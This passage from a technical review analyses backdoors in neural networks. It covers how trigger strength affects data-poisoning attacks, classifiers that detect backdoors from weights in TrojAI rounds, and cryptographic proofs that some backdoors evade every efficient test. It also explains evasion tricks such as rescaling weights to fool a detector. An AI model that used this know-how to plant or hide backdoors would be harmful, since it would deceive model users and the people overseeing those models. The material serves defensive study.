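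In this general case, the clean task is no longer exactly protected. The paper shows only that the clean risk (the average discrepancy from the best possible predictor) is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the risk on the poisoned distribution, a factor of 1.001 for n = 1,000. This bound assumes that each training example has a 1 in n chance of being the poisoned one, so about 37% of large training sets would contain no poison. The bound applies only to the models' predictions, not their weights.

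The attack theorem allows a stronger trigger at test time than in training. That makes success easier to prove, but a strong enough trigger can flip the prediction of any linear model that has some weight in the trigger's direction, including a clean one. The result for an unused direction avoids this problem because the penalty keeps the clean model's weight there at zero, so only the poisoned model responds to the trigger.

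A similar problem affects the extension to ReLU networks. The theorem covers very wide networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It proves that such a network eventually gives a long enough poisoned example, x_p, an output of at least 1 − ε. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by α multiplies the output by α, so for any clean input x and a large enough α,

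f(x + α · x_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α) ≥ α · (1 − ε) − L · R

where L limits how quickly the output changes near x_p. With ε = 0.5, L = 2 and R = 1, the output can't be negative once α reaches 4. But this step works for any input with a positive output, including a genuine image of the target class in a clean network. Only the first step, in which the network learns a positive output for the attacker's example, is specific to the backdoor.

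### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) vary the trigger's strength α in training and keep it fixed at test time. Their clean data form two normally distributed clouds with the same spread, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a fraction p of the training set, shifts them by α in the trigger direction v and relabels them as positive. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it roughly does in much modern data.

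For squared error, the component of the learned weights θ along the trigger is approximately

v · θ = Kα / (M + Nα²)

where K, M and N are positive and don't depend on α. This component rises at first and then falls towards zero. A weak trigger is hard to tell from ordinary variation, so the model learns little from it. With a very strong one, a tiny weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and that weight then responds too weakly to the ordinary trigger used at test time. Flynn and colleagues prove that the component also peaks and declines for the logistic loss.

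As a numerical example of the formulas, let μ have length 1 and the spread be 1 in every direction, with 5% poisoning, plentiful data, a negligible weight penalty and a test trigger of strength 5.

| Training strength α | Weight along trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 41% | 84% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 76% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 39% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.03 | 24% | 84% |

A clean model would have an ASR of 16% and a clean accuracy of 84%. As α grows, the backdoored solution returns to the clean one, even though the poisoned examples are still in the training set and the model fits them well.

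This return depends on the assumption that the trigger direction is nearly orthogonal to the class signal μ, and remains so after accounting for the spread of the data. Flynn and colleagues justify this by noting that random directions are nearly orthogonal and that attackers don't normally design patches to match the difference between two classes. Under this assumption, the model can fit the triggered examples without giving up any of the class signal.

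When the two directions μ and v overlap, the clean solution already has some weight along the trigger. The general formula for squared error shows that a very strong training trigger still drives this weight to zero, so the model loses part of what it used for the clean task. In the numerical case, if μ and v have a cosine of 0.6, clean accuracy approaches 79% instead of 84%. The backdoor is therefore a harmless offset in this model partly because the two directions are nearly orthogonal, which the theorem assumes.

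The theory closely matches logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes. There the trigger direction accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance in the model's scores on clean data, while noise from the limited number of training examples accounts for about 20%. This noise explains why clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. The poisoned examples become easier to fit, so the class signal regains weight relative to the noise. With unlimited data the noise vanishes, so the table shows no steady rise.

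Flynn and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the same two classes and found the same patterns. Clean accuracy rose with training strength, the ASR peaked and then fell, and triggers in low-variance directions worked best. The proofs don't cover this network, but the matching results suggest that the competition between clean and triggered examples works similarly in deep networks.

### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

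In all the linear models, the features are fixed and training only decides how to weigh them. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, add one nonlinear feature:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2) · (u · x)² + c

Here u is the direction the added neuron responds to, and β is the strength of its response. The clean data are again two normally distributed clouds. The solution for clean data has β = 0, so it doesn't use the neuron. When a share p of one class is poisoned and u is aligned with the trigger, β becomes non-zero and the neuron detects the trigger. For small p, β is proportional to p, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to p².

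Let S be the distance of each class centre from the midpoint and A the size of the trigger, both in units of the data's spread. For a trigger orthogonal to the class signal and a small p,

ASR ≈ Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · pA⁴/(4 + pA⁴))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A purely linear model has pA²/(2 + pA²) as the last factor. With S = 1.5, A = 5 and p = 1%, the formulas give an ASR of 77% with the detector and 14% without it. A clean model's ASR would be 7%, and all three models have a clean accuracy of about 93%. To keep the same ASR with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong with the detector and 10 times as strong without it.

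In this model, a stronger trigger raises the attack success rate, though never quite to 100%. This is consistent with the finding of Flynn and colleagues because Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and testing, so a smaller weight doesn't hurt the attack when the trigger is larger.

Their formula divides the trigger's size by the spread of the data in its direction, so for a given size, triggers along low-variance directions should need less poison. This matches the other theories, although their text appears to disagree, since it describes triggers along high-variance directions as needing less. Their experiments on images used only the highest-variance direction, so they don't test whether low-variance directions need less poison.

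Seddik and Seddik also trained ordinary networks in two ways, either keeping the features nearly fixed or letting them change. The networks with changing features needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate, on synthetic data and three image datasets. Linear theory may therefore underestimate how easily a deep network learns a backdoor, even if it correctly describes which directions make a backdoor easy to learn.

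### One basin by construction

The linear models can't test the separate-basins picture because their training losses are convex in the weights. A convex loss can't have a barrier along a straight line, as in the two-weight example, so no dataset can produce a clean-loss barrier between a clean and a backdoored linear model. Convex models can still show when a backdoor is separable, because how much clean loss rises at the backdoored solution depends on the data.

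The exact theory of the quadratic neuron has the same limitation. Seddik and Seddik fix u in the direction most sensitive to the trigger and solve only for w, β and c, which is again a convex problem with a single minimum. When they trained u as well, it kept 60% to 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger, so fixing u is a reasonable simplification for predicting the ASR. But fixing u also removes the part of the problem that could have produced several basins.

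Training u makes the loss non-convex, and a barrier can then appear between u and −u. Both give the same function because the neuron squares its input, but at the midpoint of the straight line between them, u is zero and the detector vanishes. With little poison and a strong trigger, the detector hardly affects clean inputs, so clean loss stays nearly flat along this line while the attack weakens or fails. As with swapped neurons, this barrier lies between two copies of the same backdoored model, so it is not evidence about whether clean and backdoored models occupy different basins.

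The linear results apply most directly to networks whose features barely change during training. For these networks, the first derivation holds approximately if we replace each input with the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to the weights. This may partly explain why subtracting a trigger direction worked well on fine-tuned CLIP models, which start close to a good solution, but nobody has shown that those models stay within the linear range.

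Linear models don't fully account for how deep networks behave under fine-tuning. In a linear model with an unused trigger direction, the backdoored solution already minimises the clean squared error. The gradient on clean data is therefore zero, and further training on that data would leave the backdoor intact unless the weights are penalised. But the BadNets networks that Pham and colleagues fine-tuned lost their backdoors almost completely. Either their triggers overlapped with features present in clean images, or the features changed during fine-tuning. A linear model with fixed features can represent only the overlap.

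## Can backdoored weights be told from clean ones?

If backdoored and clean networks occupied separable regions of weight space, a test could tell them apart by examining their weights, without the trigger or running the network. Such tests work well on several benchmark collections of networks. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some networks no practical test can work.

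### Classifiers trained on weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated each network as one data point and each of its weights as a feature. They trained a logistic regression on networks labelled clean or backdoored, which means looking for a flat boundary in weight space between the two groups.

The evidence comes from networks held out of training, because a boundary that separates the training networks exists for almost any labelling of a few hundred points in millions of dimensions. Huster and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that the test gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

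They kept the 1,000 weights that, taken one at a time, best separated backdoored networks from clean ones. Where all the networks came from one pretrained model, they also subtracted that model's weights from each network's, so the classifier worked on the differences, called task vectors. The table shows their results in TrojAI, a US government programme that publishes collections of clean and backdoored networks and scores detectors on hidden test sets.

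| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled networks | Architectures | AUC | Best competing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

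Apart from round 13, these are strong results for such a simple method, but it generally needs about 50 training networks. In round 9, each classifier had only about 23, and many did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added networks from the test set to the training set, the average AUC on a separate set was 0.77.

The average weight sizes of clean and backdoored ResNets in round 11 overlapped so much that a test based on them did no better than chance, even though one might expect a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger to have larger weights. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each weight matrix separately reached 64% accuracy.

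### Sorting away the order of the neurons

Permutation symmetry makes individual weights unreliable as features. In the four-neuron network, the trigger detector's outgoing weight of 3 belongs to neuron 3 in the original and to neuron 4 in the copy, so a test of neuron 3 alone misses the backdoor in the copy. Sorting the outgoing weights from lowest to highest gives −2, 0, 2, 3 for both the original and the copy, and −2, 0, 0, 2 for a clean network, so the largest weight distinguishes the two backdoored networks from the clean one.

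Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each weight matrix. Sorting removes the information about which neurons connect to which and leaves only the distribution of values. They compared sorted and unsorted weights on round 11 and on the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with 250 labelled networks per task, half of them backdoored by attacks meant to evade detection.

| Network and data | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
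|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps most when the networks start from different random weights. When they start from the same pretrained weights, a given weight has much the same role in every network, and sorting discards that information. How much this hurts detection is uncertain, because the sorted method scored 0.99 on the official test set for round 11. Unsorted weights also worked for the reinforcement-learning networks, which started from random weights, so permutation doesn't always prevent detection.

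These results show that backdoors often change the distribution of the weights in similar ways, at least among networks with the same architecture and training method. This counts against the strongest version of the third picture, in which nothing in weight space separates backdoored networks from clean ones.

### Attacks and architectures outside the training set

A rule that works only on the collection of networks it came from would still be consistent with the third picture, so Huster and colleagues tested whether the classifier transfers to a new trigger. They trained 400 networks from random weights on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They then fitted the classifier to networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was 0.97 and 0.99 for convolutional networks, and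 0.83 and 1.00 for fully connected ones. With unsorted weights, it was between 0.45 and 0.63.

The trace therefore isn't specific to one trigger, and it may not be specific to triggers at all. Poisoned training sets usually contain images with wrong labels, and learning these could by itself change the distribution of the weights. A useful control would be networks trained with the same share of wrong labels but no trigger.

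Transfer failed in round 13, where the training and test networks differed in their triggers and in other ways. The AUC was 0.52, no better than guessing. The best competing method reached 0.93 by reconstructing triggers, so the backdoors were detectable, but not with a boundary learned from the training networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a partial improvement on an object-detection round from February 2023, apparently the same one. A classifier designed to ignore the order of the neurons had an AUC of 0.51 when it used the networks' gradients. Its AUC rose to 0.76 when it used statistics on how the networks misclassified triggered inputs, so the improvement didn't come from the weights alone.

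Nobody can yet say whether the trace carries over to new architectures. Huster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each architecture because their method needs weight lists of the same shape. One could compare layers of different widths by taking the same number of quantiles from each, but they did not try this. They found that detection on question answering worked less well for RoBERTa than for two simpler language models. This fits an earlier conjecture that a network with spare capacity can store a backdoor while disturbing its other weights less.

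### What it means for no efficient test to exist

An attacker can also change the weights after training. In the four-neuron network, doubling the trigger detector's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The sorted outgoing weights become −2, 0, 1.5, 2. The earlier test fails because the largest weight is now the same as in the clean network. A test that multiplies each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights would find the backdoor again. To end this back-and-forth, the attacker would need a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

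Cryptographers do this with computational indistinguishability. Suppose one procedure produces clean networks and another produces backdoored ones. A test receives a network from one of them and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

advantage = | P(flag, given a backdoored network) − P(flag, given a clean network) |

A test that flags 70% of backdoored networks and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as the number of inputs. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other such power.

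The definition limits how long a test can run, but not what information it can use. No efficient test can tell an encrypted message from random noise, but someone with unlimited time could try every key. Unlimited time might likewise be enough to recognise the backdoored networks.

Under this definition, any quantity that an efficient program can compute from the weights must have almost the same distribution in backdoored and clean networks. Otherwise, a threshold on that quantity would be a successful test. This applies to geometric quantities such as the sizes of the layers, the curvature of the clean loss, and the loss barrier on a straight line to another network. It doesn't apply to triggered loss, because computing that requires the secret trigger.

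### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The more general one is that if secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. A black-box test can choose inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the weights. The theorem doesn't cover tests that inspect the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that such tests may reveal this backdoor.

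The other result covers white-box tests, which receive all the weights. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses one hidden layer of cosine neurons with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. By Theorem 6.3, this method has a backdoor that no efficient white-box test can detect, whatever the data distribution. The attacker can flip the classification of an input by changing at most d^(1/c) of its d components, for any constant c. With a million components and c = 3, that is at most 100 changes.

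The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- At least one of two standard problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) is hard even for quantum computers.
- The trained network's score is never too close to the decision threshold. This ensures that the backdoor works, and is not needed to hide it.

The guarantee holds even if the tester has the training data and the attacker ran the prescribed algorithm on that data and controlled only the random numbers it used. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. They call the white-box result a proof of concept, since most real networks also train their hidden layers.

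### The 2026 extension to trained classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box guarantee to pretrained image classifiers whose last layers are fully connected. Trained weights have no known distribution to compare with, so the paper defines a clean reference distribution by adding random noise to some of the original classifier's final weights. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a change along a secret direction.

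Telling backdoored weights from clean ones is a case of sparse PCA detection, which means deciding whether random vectors vary equally in all directions or vary more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. If that direction uses 22 of 512 coordinates, there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose them. Researchers believe that no efficient method succeeds when the extra variation is weak enough.

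Let d be the number of inputs to a layer, k the number of coordinates in the secret direction (at most about √d), and m the number of altered neurons. Let θ be the extra variance along the secret direction divided by the noise variance. Theorem 6.5 assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard, that the number of altered layers is fixed, and that

θ / (k · √(log d / m)) → 0 as d grows

Every efficient test then has an advantage that tends to zero. This is weaker than the 2022 guarantee because the advantage may shrink slowly.

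The reference also has to count as clean. To meet this requirement, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the original classifier's top score exceeds the others by a clear margin on nearly all inputs and that the noise is too small to change which score is highest. In their experiments, the reference gave the same label as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images.

The theorem's main condition is much harder to reconcile with the experiments. It requires the ratio of θ/k to √(log d / m) to tend to zero. For ResNet-18, θ/k was between 419 and 1,164, while √(log d / m) is only about 0.8 with ten altered neurons, so the ratio was more than 500. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k doesn't systematically increase with d across their three architectures. But the condition requires the ratio to shrink, and results from three fixed sizes can't establish a limit.

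Two simple tests suggest that the guarantee doesn't protect these particular networks. The proof allows the tester to know the original weights, and such a tester could detect the backdoor by measuring how far the weights have moved. In units of the noise variance, the noise changes each altered neuron's weights by a squared distance of about 512, while the secret change adds at least 9,200 on average. Even without the original weights, a tester could measure clean accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 86.8% in the reference networks and 78.3% in the backdoored ones. Accuracy would help much less with the vision transformer, where the averages were 97.5% and 97.3%.

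Choudhary and colleagues tested three published detectors, all based on reconstructing triggers, and found an average advantage of 0.12. They did not test a classifier trained on weights, so their experiments don't show whether the method of Huster and colleagues would have worked.

### What the orthogonality checks support

The 2026 paper also tests whether the secret direction is orthogonal to the clean weights and to the clean activations entering the layer. These checks support Theorem 6.1, not the undetectability theorem. Theorem 6.1 says that the backdoor's signal passes through the layer, and it assumes exact orthogonality and that each altered neuron is active often enough on clean inputs. The table gives the ranges of the average cosines over three datasets. The reference value, √(k/d), is the scale the paper expects for a random sparse direction.

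| Architecture | Reference value | Cosine with clean weights | Cosine with clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.088 | 0.017–0.058 | 0.195–0.300 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.207 | 0.222–0.257 | 0.266–0.312 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.070–0.127 | 0.112–0.178 |

For ResNet-18, the cosines with clean weights are above the reference value on all three datasets, although Choudhary and colleagues write that they are at or below it everywhere. The cosines with clean activations are too high for both convolutional architectures. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the direction in practice. Even without exact orthogonality, the attack reached an average ASR of 93.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

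### Typical networks and the worst case

The successful classifiers and the impossibility theorems are compatible. Huster and colleagues show that an efficient test exists for many collections of networks made by known training procedures, while the theorems show that an attacker can design a procedure for which none exists. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because earlier methods find statistical traces of them.

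Training a detector on more labelled examples wouldn't get around the 2022 white-box theorem. Anyone who knows the attacker's algorithm can generate clean and backdoored networks with fresh secrets and train a classifier on them. This procedure is an efficient test, so the theorem implies that it would fail too.

The 2026 theorem leaves more room for a practical detector than the 2022 white-box theorem, because its clean reference is a network with deliberately added noise, which ordinary training doesn't produce. A detector that recognised the noise would flag the reference and the backdoored network equally often, so its advantage would be zero, but it might still pass ordinary clean networks. Choudhary and colleagues would call this detector unsound because it flags the reference, which behaves like a clean model. A website that screens uploaded models might accept those false positives.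 The 2022 theorem rules out such a detector for random Fourier features, because that theorem's clean networks come from the ordinary training algorithm.

### Existence, detection and repair

A region of backdoored weights can exist even if no efficient test can tell whether a network lies in it. For a given trigger and target, the region is the set of weights where triggered loss is low. Goldwasser and colleagues note that problems closely related to the one behind their white-box theorem can be solved from a moderate number of samples, given unlimited computing time. The weights can contain the information that separates backdoored networks from clean ones even though no efficient program can extract it.

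Being able to detect backdoored weights doesn't give us a way to remove the backdoor either. Rescaling the four-neuron network moved it to the clean side of the test on its largest outgoing weight, but its backdoor worked exactly as before. Moving a real network across a classifier's boundary could likewise change the classifier's output and leave the backdoor intact.

A defender can also repair a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor, for example by fine-tuning every network they receive. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their backdoored networks for 20 epochs, using a clean set 1% as large as the training set.

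| Architecture | CIFAR-10: ASR before → after | SVHN: ASR before → after | GTSRB: ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → above 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → above 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The same backdoor construction can be easy or hard to remove, depending on the network and the data. An undetectable backdoor won't necessarily survive fine-tuning, because the definition of undetectability doesn't cover how the loss on triggered inputs changes when the weights move.

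Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that doesn't change the weights. It averages the network's output over many noisy copies of each input, so that a small change to the input can't change the result much. They prove that the predictions stay nearly as accurate if the input distribution and the true relationship between inputs and outputs are smooth enough. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level may be able to make a larger change.

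Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that gradient descent cannot repair every backdoored network. Every neural network has an equivalent of similar size whose gradient is zero for every loss, so fine-tuning never changes its weights. That would look suspicious to anyone who tried to train it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.
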